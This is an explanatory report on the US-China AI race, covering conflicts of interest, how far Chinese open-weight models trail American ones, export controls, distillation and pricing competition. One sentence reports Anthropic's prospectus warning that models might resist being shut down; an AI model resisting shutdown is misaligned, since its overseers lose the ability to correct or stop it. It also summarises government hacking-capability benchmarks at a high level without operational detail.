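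Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes a more careful version of the charge in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He believes many people in the labs hold their views on safety "very genuinely", but he doesn't want governments to let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI at King's College London, calls the timing of the requests for a slowdown "very suspicious" and thinks the labs are worried about both safety and their business.

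CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, and says models might resist being shut down. But companies routinely list everything that could go wrong before they sell shares, and Mowshowitz, who takes these dangers very seriously, complains that Anthropic plays them down. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to impress investors, the prospectus would be the natural place to emphasize it, so this counts against that idea. It is weaker evidence against Doctorow's theory, in which the audience is the government.

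Anthropic's terms for slowing down don't show whether it is sincere either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down alone and that the whole industry must do so together. A sincere lab would want this because slowing down alone might let a less careful developer take the lead, but a would-be cartel would want it too. Anthropic's support for a costly rule that didn't hinder Chinese competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

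The Chinese hacking group that Anthropic described was a real danger, even though Anthropic had an interest in publicising it. But the hackers used Claude, a closed American model, which weakens the commercially useful argument that the attack is a reason to ban Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who makes that argument has to explain why keeping Claude's weights private didn't prevent the attack.

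### Open-model advocates have interests too

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of companies host open models. It also gains if Washington lets it sell to China. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the weakening consensus behind chip controls partly to American technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under those controls. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, so it will also make money if the closed labs do well.

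The newsletter Platformer wrote that Zuckerberg's case for open models, published in August 2026, included proposals that "map neatly" to Meta's commercial interests. For example, he wanted to keep export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the Chinese companies whose open models compete with Meta's.

People who deny that there is a race can also have interests. In April 2026, the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan told a panel at the US Capitol that the race was "an inaccurate narrative". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group with its own agenda, objected that Xue advises China's State Council, which would benefit if America relaxed. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, and names that funder among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

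So many parties have a stake in the debate that it makes little sense to believe whoever has the least to gain. Von Thun would rather stop companies from deciding which risks are acceptable. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, secure them against hackers and report serious incidents.

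## How far behind are Chinese open-weight models, and why?

People who argue about the race disagree about the size of the American lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind", according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers the risks of AI. Sacks said six to nine months. Most estimates with a stated method are between four and eight months for 2026. The gap would probably be larger if Chinese labs had only Chinese chips and ideas to work with.

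### How to turn test scores into months

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure the capability gap, you take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that reached it, and count the months between the two releases.

By Epoch AI's scores, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind the American models. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026, and it scores 152.72. The best American model in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.48. The first to pass GLM-5.2's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.43 and came out on 18 November 2025, 210 days before GLM-5.2.

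Another way to estimate the lag is from the difference in scores. When GLM-5.2 came out, the top American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 8.6 points ahead. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8.6 points is a little over seven months of progress. The two methods give similar results here, but they can diverge if progress speeds up. At 28 points a year, 8.6 points would take less than four months. The lag in months could therefore shrink even if the gap in ability stayed the same.

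A gap calculated from one model is very rough. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.2's score is about 149 to 160. If the model had scored 2.5 points higher, the first American model to match it would have been Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and the gap would have been about four months instead of seven.

Epoch AI estimated the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, open models were four months behind on average. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright. Six months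 is the better guide to the likely gap, because the 5% rule can count an open model as having caught up when it is probably still behind.

### Why the estimates differ

The shortest recent estimate is from Graylin, who wrote for the Asia Society in spring 2026 that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. The longest is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives one from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

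| Estimate | What it compares | When | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Chinese and American models | Spring 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Mozilla, in Ahmed | Open and closed models | September 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open models and closed models | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 |
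| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models | December 2026 | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | 8 |

Some Chinese models are closed, so comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing China with the United States. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.19 on Epoch's index on 19 May 2026, slightly higher than the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored four weeks later. The best Chinese model was therefore six months behind Gemini 3 Pro, and the best downloadable one was seven months behind.

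CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap looks like an outlier more because of the model it evaluated than because of politics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but Epoch's index shows almost the same gap for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.73, just below GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model so far, while Epoch gives a higher score to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro. K2.6 was only five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

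Graylin doesn't say how he arrived at two to three months, and even the smallest gap Epoch found between 2023 and 2025 was four months. He also mentions a difference of a few percent in test scores, which can easily sound like a short time lag. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the two countries' best models 2.7% apart, which it called near parity. According to Inc. Russia, Bloomberg Intelligence later put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May.

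Percentages like these are a poor guide to how far behind a model is in time. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores only about 5% lower than Claude Fable 5, which was released a week before GLM-5.2. But the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only about 22% lower than Fable 5, despite more than three years of rapid progress between them.

### What public tests leave out

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed government evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model from this year. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and tested it on nine current benchmarks in mathematics, science, software and hacking. These are some of the scores, in percent. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not on general release.

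| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Hard school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

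The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, because they all get nearly everything right. Including tests like this in an average makes the gap look smaller than it is.

PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so no developer could have tuned a model to it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and some people in Silicon Valley agreed, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. However, outsiders can't check a private test, and a single one is weak evidence.

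Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's index, which Moonshot did not design, so choosing favourable tests doesn't fully explain its strong results.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. Yet GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, because American models became much better at hacking in the spring of 2026. A gap of a few months can therefore mean a large gap in ability when models are improving quickly.

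Kimi K3 narrowed this gap but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on ExploitBench's 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

The same testers had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company. But a mistake at one step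 can spoil later ones, and K3's weakness is much clearer in this long task than in a science quiz.

Chinese models have done better in other rankings. In October 2026 DeepSeek came second overall in a cybersecurity ranking, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper. DeepSeek may have improved since the spring, but safeguards could also explain part of the difference. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see what they could do at their best, while the public versions refuse many hacking tasks.

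Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. Suppose Chinese labs' released models are six months behind American ones, but American labs hold back their best models for three months while Chinese labs release theirs immediately. The real gap would be nine months. It would be smaller if Chinese labs also held models back, and nobody outside the companies knows how much either side is holding back.

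### Is the gap closing?

Estimates disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. The UK institute estimated that Chinese open models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by summer 2026. CAISI saw the gap widening, while The Decoder noted that it had stayed fairly steady on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch found that open models were three months behind closed ones between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026.

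SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, thinks the gap moves in cycles, which would explain most of this. A frontier lab makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. In each new cycle, open models have taken about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. The gap can therefore seem to be closing for good at the end of a cycle, just before the next breakthrough widens it again.

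This pattern was easy to see in 2026. Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On 26 October, 박 put its successor, K3.1 Pro, only three points behind the best American model. A month later, Ahmed reported an 18-point gap, with K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring method in between, but new American models had also come out.

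There is little sign that the gap is steadily growing or shrinking. Ahmed reports a forecast that it could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and cracks down on distillation. But he also reports Epoch's recent estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is similar to earlier estimates.

### Chips and export controls

The 16-fold American lead in computing power should by itself put China about 13 months behind, according to researchers whom 80,000 Hours cites.

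Chinese labs have a sixteenth of America's chips, which leaves them four doublings short. If each missing doubling adds the same delay, a 13-month gap works out to about three and a quarter months per doubling. The actual gap of six and a half months would then correspond to two missing doublings, or a quarter of America's chips, so some other factor must be making up for the fourfold difference.

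The result depends heavily on the estimate of 16. Kahl's figures for the two countries' shares of the world's computing power imply that America has seven times as much as China, which by the same rule would put China about nine months behind. The founder of DeepSeek has told investors that America has 20 times as much, which would put China about 14 months behind.

Export controls explain much of the shortage. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, from selling them to China. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. 80,000 Hours estimates that, as a result, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power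 as China.

Chinese labs make up some of the difference with American chips. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, meant mostly for games and design, that fall just within US export limits. Smugglers supply other chips, in one case by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Renting is the largest source, because Chinese companies are allowed to use Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres even when they aren't allowed to buy them. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

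Fersht thinks the controls backfired, and Graylin points out that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the rules.

There is good evidence that Chinese models are efficient. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has almost the same score as GPT-5, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. It estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many, though it calls that figure speculative. American rules have also made fast memory scarce for Chinese developers. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek has said that its V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to keep track of the text it is working on.

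But V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5, and its makers could use everything researchers had published in the meantime. Matching an older model cheaply is easier than building it first. Chinese labs' behaviour also supports Cain's view that they would be closer to the frontier without the controls. Companies have relabelled smuggled chips and carried hard drives to Malaysia to use more chips there, which they would not do if the shortage benefited them. The controls seem to have made Chinese labs more efficient but still left them further behind than they would otherwise have been.

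The controls also work better when governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export chips, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports have added to the shortage.

### What distillation can explain

American labs and officials attribute much of the rest of Chinese labs' progress to distillation. In its 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic says that Chinese labs have come close to American ones only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

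That is about 1.7 million messages a day, far more than a few curious engineers would send. It is evidence of scale, but not of how many of the answers Alibaba trained on or how much they improved Qwen.

The US government has made the same charge. According to The Korea Times, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. It also found that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models, and China pays for that help.

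The most specific accusation comes from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, who said Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's poor results in hacking. Fable's safeguards block a lot of hacking work, so a model trained on its answers would see few good examples. That is plausible, but a model would have the same weakness without distillation if its lab had too few chips to train it on long hacking tasks.

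The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, but 18 days is far too short to build a whole 2.8-trillion-parameter model from them. Moonshot could have been training on answers from older Claude models for much longer.

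*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, similarly argues that distillation shortens the last and most expensive stage of development, from a strong pre-trained model to one near the frontier. A lab still needs a strong model to start with, and Sequoia credits Chinese labs with world-class researchers, substantial computing power and good engineering.

Graylin thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation. He says most labs, including those in the United States, distil their own models and one another's. Researchers in China also publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, which is good evidence that Chinese labs can innovate, though a talented lab can still save time by copying.

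IFP, the think tank behind the 16-fold figure, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, which is like having four times as many chips. This matches the missing doublings exactly, but distillation may not be the only cause. The difference between 13 months and six and a half also reflects anything else that helps a follower, such as cheaper data and proven methods. Even a perfectly effective ban on distillation would probably set China back by less than six months, because Chinese researchers could still read papers and hire good engineers.

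### Does American progress carry its rivals forward?

Progress at American labs helps Chinese labs to a large extent. When an American lab sells access to a new model, it shows its rivals what is possible and gives them outputs to train their own models on. People who think the country with the best AI wins may want labs to keep their best models private, but a private model brings in no revenue to fund the next one. A bigger American breakthrough also gives Chinese labs more to learn from, so it doesn't guarantee a longer lead.

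Judging by most general tests, an American lab has about half a year to recover the cost of a new model before a free one can do the same work. It has more time when the work is difficult software or hacking tasks.

China's reliance on American models also weakens the argument that America can't slow down because China would keep going, although Chinese labs could still make discoveries of their own.

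American companies also benefit from Chinese models. Cursor, for example, built one of its coding models by further training Kimi K2.5. This exchange is positive-sum for programmers, who get better and cheaper tools from both countries. It is less welcome to military planners because it also spreads hacking skills, and K3 could already complete an attack on a small, undefended network without human help.

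## Do cheap Chinese models take customers and revenue from American labs?

Chinese models now account for a large share of usage on the AI marketplaces that publish figures, but a much smaller share of revenue. Meanwhile, American labs' sales have grown quickly. That could change, because in the summer of 2026 Chinese labs began selling models good enough for some of the expensive work.

### Who uses Chinese models

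The most quoted figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter. In one week of November 2025, one of its nine most used models was Chinese. A year later, six were, and Chinese models had led in weekly usage for 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Total weekly traffic grew about 29-fold over that year, from 7.18 trillion tokens to 210 trillion.

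Reports often exaggerate the Chinese lead in usage. For the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, a ratio of more than four to one. For the same week, *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (Dong-Ilbo, 2026) gives Chinese companies about 48% of requests and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together 40.3%. Requests vary in length, which may explain part of the difference. However, Chu's two figures add up to only 106 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens, so they must leave out many models. Yicai Global's national totals for November cover only the nine most popular models. Counting only the top models would miss a larger share of American traffic than of Chinese traffic if American traffic is spread over more models.

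DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish report from about the start of December, has the same problem. It says Chinese models get nine times as much use as American ones and account for about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic. Both could be true of the whole marketplace only if other countries' models had about a quarter of the traffic. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had 0.6% over a year, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. Two-thirds is the more believable figure.

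OpenRouter's data also leaves out most of the market. It doesn't cover people who use chatbot apps, businesses that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, or anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. The first two groups probably include most of OpenAI's customers, which would explain why OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking in the year that Journal du Net studied. The third group uses open-weight models, so leaving it out makes Chinese models look less popular than they are.

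Some of the traffic brings in no money. Journal du Net calculated that free versions of Chinese models made up about 10% of the total. In late October, a free MiniMax model ranked third for the week, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*.

The ATOM report, a study that Sequoia Capital cites, found that Qwen's share of newly modified open models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This figure doesn't measure the use of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, because nobody can download those to modify them. It mostly shows Qwen overtaking Llama and other free models. It also leaves out modified versions that companies keep private, and counts an abandoned experiment the same as a product with a million users.

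Surveys of companies have favoured the American labs, but the results go out of date quickly. In 2025, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders and found that businesses were concentrating their spending on a few closed models. Even in June 2026, only about one in eight of the large companies using a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel had tried an open-weight model there, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

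American labs are also well ahead with the general public. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice that many every week, according to 80,000 Hours.

Developers in Africa have often chosen Chinese models, which they can adapt and run themselves without paying for each use. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Munga (2026) argues that they choose these models for what they offer, not out of a preference for China, and might switch if America offered something better. Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to the article, compared with 83,000 for Google's models, which rank second. Google's total suggests that American companies can compete for these developers when they release open models.

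### Which country uses AI more?

A *Foreign Affairs* essay from November 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that America is ahead of China at using AI in the economy. Many people who accept that America builds the best models still think China is better at using them. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, said in October that China was far ahead.

The essay's best example is small Chinese hospitals, which tried to use DeepSeek's models after the company became famous in early 2025 and found that they lacked the computer systems to collect the necessary data. Many rural hospitals still kept patient records on paper, whereas 95% of American doctors use electronic records. American companies are also more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. A company that already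 uses such software can add AI to it fairly easily.

Some of this evidence is old, including a cloud index from 2022 and counts of research papers from 2015 to 2019, and it doesn't rule out a Chinese lead in factories. But surveys give the essay some support. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% in China. China had more users, about 150 million to 58 million, because its population is much larger. A McKinsey survey from earlier that year found almost no difference between the two regions.

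If the essay is right, it helps explain why Chinese labs earn so little. American labs sell to companies at home that are used to paying for software, while Chinese labs have a much smaller home market of such companies.

### How cheap are the models?

The price difference depends a lot on which models you compare.

| When in 2026 | What the price buys | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
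| July | An average test task | DeepSeek's best model $0.04, Kimi K3 $0.95 | Claude Fable 5 $2.75 |
| September | A million tokens of output | DeepSeek V4 Pro $3.96 | Claude Opus 5.5 $20 |
| October | A million tokens of input | DeepSeek from $0.15 | GPT-6.1 Sol $2, Claude Opus 5.5 $4 |

The July figures come from Artificial Analysis tests reported by Hindustan Times. Global Times (2026) gives the September prices and Dong-A Ilbo the October ones. Fable cost almost 70 times as much as DeepSeek in the first row, but Opus 5.5 cost only five times as much as DeepSeek in the second.

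Some open-weight models are not much cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July for a typical mix of nine tokens read for every one written. The median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek's small V4 Flash cost about 90% less.

Prices per token can also be misleading. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, recommends comparing the cost of finishing a task, according to World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*. A model at half the price per token saves nothing if it needs twice as many tokens, and it may cost more if someone has to correct its work.

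### Why free weights push prices down

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Suppose it costs a hosting company 15 cents to process a million tokens, including hardware and electricity. If one host charges 30 cents, another can take its customers by charging 25, and a third can charge 20. The price keeps falling until it is close to 15 cents, below which hosts would lose money.

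The model's developer has to compete with these hosts. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18. By about the start of December, more than 40 hosts were selling V4 Flash's successor on OpenRouter. At prices like these, the developer recovers little or none of its training costs unless it can run the model more cheaply than the other hosts.

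A developer can resist by making a model that few hosts can run or by charging hosts for a licence. Moonshot has done both with K3.

Open-weight models put indirect pressure on closed labs by limiting their prices. If an open-weight model can summarise an email for a tenth of a cent, an American lab can't charge much more for the same summary. As open-weight models improve, this limit extends to harder tasks.

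Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99%, according to Fortune (2026), but Chu reports that DeepSeek raised the price of its flagship model in mid-August. A company trying only to drive its rivals out of business would be unlikely to raise its prices.

Customers of Vercel, whose gateway sells access to many companies' models, paid 13.6% less per token in July 2026 than in June, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The average price would hardly have changed if they had used the same mix of models as in June, so almost all of the saving came from sending more work to cheap models, including American ones. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% because most of its extra traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, a very cheap model.

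### What happens when a business switches

Suppose a business gives Fable 100 tasks at the July price of $2.75 each, for a total of $275. It then finds that DeepSeek can do 95 of them well enough at $0.04 each, and keeps only the five hardest on Fable.

| | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95 | $3.80 |
| Fable | 5 | $13.75 |
| Total | 100 | $17.55 |

Anthropic's revenue from this customer has fallen by 95%, from $275 to $13.75, even though Fable gets 78% of the spending for doing 5% of the tasks.

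Almost none of the money Anthropic loses goes to China. Anthropic loses $261.25, DeepSeek receives $3.80, and the customer saves the other $257.45. If the customer uses an American host, DeepSeek may receive nothing. The switch is negative-sum for the two labs, because Anthropic loses far more than DeepSeek gains. If the work is equally good, the switch is only a transfer once the customer is included, and the customer can spend the savings on something else.

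Anthropic gets its old revenue back if the customer gives Fable 100 hard tasks instead of five. If one task in 20 is still hard, the customer would need to have 2,000 tasks in total. It would pay $275 for Fable and $76 for DeepSeek, or $351 for 20 times as much work. OpenRouter's traffic grew more than 20-fold in a year, but much of that growth came from easy work and new customers, so it isn't evidence that demand for hard work grew as fast.

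The example probably exaggerates Anthropic's loss. Few businesses would have paid for Fable to do simple jobs, a choice Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla compared in Axios to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". The five hardest tasks also probably cost more than the $2.75 average.

The business could also move to Opus 5, a Claude model that costs about half as much per token as Fable 5. If Opus needed the same number of tokens, moving the 95 tasks to it would cut the bill to about $144, all still paid to Anthropic. In August, nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway reduced their use of it, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic's share of all spending barely changed, at 64%.

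### Have American labs lost revenue?

The American labs' total sales show no sign that they are losing customers or revenue to cheap Chinese models. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (what they would earn in a year at the current month's rate) at $100 billion by July 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as the two labs, according to 80,000 Hours, which would be roughly $10 billion.

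The timing also makes it hard to argue that Chinese models simply took customers from American labs. Chinese models took a lasting lead on OpenRouter around 19 March 2026. Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled, from about $4.7 billion in January to March to $11.6 billion in April to June, according to its accounts.

Figures from Vercel's gateway show how both can happen at once. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers the months up to June, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) covers August, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, covers September.

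| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | 23% |

In July, Vercel's "open-weight" figures covered four Chinese labs: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel's customers mostly build apps and websites. Vercel estimates their spending from the labs' list prices, so the estimates don't account for discounts or cheaper hosts.

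Total spending on the gateway rose by 37% in July. For every $100 customers spent in June, they spent $137 in July, with about $12 going to the four Chinese labs and $125 to everyone else. Everyone else received at most $100 in June, so their sales grew by at least about a quarter in a month when the Chinese labs' share more than doubled.

Google did lose business. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from 24% in June to 10.7% in July. Total traffic grew 59%, so for every 100 tokens the gateway handled in June, Google's traffic fell from 24 to about 17, while Anthropic's rose from about 32 to 47. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants. Google had been selling cheap models for fairly easy work, where DeepSeek could undercut it.

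DeepSeek gained very little money from this, and its share of spending hardly changed. Vercel says that DeepSeek and Claude Opus "were never competing", because customers first decide how good a model they need and then look for the cheapest one at that level. That describes the spring of 2026 reasonably well, but it fits the months since less well. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July. Their new models cost over 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's and can do longer, harder jobs.

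Vercel says demand for K3 was "new rather than diverted", on the grounds that Moonshot's older models lost little traffic when K3 arrived. This shows that K3 didn't take much work from them, but it doesn't show whether K3 took work from Claude.

The September spending figures should worry American labs more than the token counts do. Closed models' share of spending on the gateway fell from about 91% in July to 77% in September. Total spending would have had to grow by 19% over those two months for closed models' sales to stay level. It grew by more than that in July alone, so their sales may still have risen. But a lab whose share falls this quickly needs the whole market to keep growing very fast to maintain its sales.

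American labs might have earned still more without Chinese competition. The start-up founder bturtel argues in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that they could have charged higher prices, which is probably true, since customers would have had fewer alternatives. But higher prices would also have put some customers off, so multiplying the number of tokens that went to DeepSeek by the price of Claude doesn't show how much the labs have lost.

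Shares of use are always zero-sum, and the market has therefore been close to zero-sum for some cheap, easy work. But revenue as a whole has not been zero-sum, because American and Chinese labs' sales have both grown. Where Chinese models have replaced American ones, customers have saved most of the money they would have paid American labs.

Chinese labs also compete hard with one another. DeepSeek's share of open-model use fell from almost 80% in early 2025 to 40% by the end of the year as Qwen and other Chinese models gained share, according to Tunguz (2025).

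### How easily do customers switch?

Bturtel thinks language model companies can't sell at a loss for a few years and then raise their prices, because their customers aren't locked in. The models all take ordinary language as input, and a developer can often replace one with another by changing a single setting.

Customers seem to switch models easily. Between June and July, three in five of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway moved at least a quarter of their work to different models. A typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a "half-life" of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). After Fable 5's suspension ended in July, its traffic recovered almost completely, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it.

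But people sign up for a gateway partly because it makes switching easy, so they are probably less loyal than most customers. According to Fortune, a typical large company signed a contract with one frontier lab in 2024, sent all its work there and never reconsidered. Its lawyers and security staff would have to approve a new supplier, which takes longer than changing a line of code. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said in August that large companies had only begun to adopt open-weight models. American labs may still have many customers who could save money by leaving but haven't looked into it.

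Developers have to do more work to replace a model they have retrained, but some still switch. The makers of Sunflower, a model for Uganda's languages, built it on Qwen 3 and then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga reports that Gemma cost about as much to train but needed less computing power to run. It could also fit on a phone and handle speech, which matters where many people can't read.

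Sequoia Capital warns that companies relying on new Qwen models would fall behind if Alibaba stopped publishing them, but they could switch to another good open model if one existed.

Because customers can easily switch models, it is hard for either country to win this market permanently. A Chinese lab that drove out its rivals with low prices would lose its customers once it raised prices, as long as someone could still offer an alternative.

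### Who can afford a price war?

Bturtel compares Chinese AI with solar panels and electric cars, which Chinese companies sold cheaply, with help from government subsidies, until they dominated the world market. On this view, a price war suits Chinese labs because they depend less on profits to attract funding. Government support does lower their costs, and Alibaba can pay for models with money from its other businesses.

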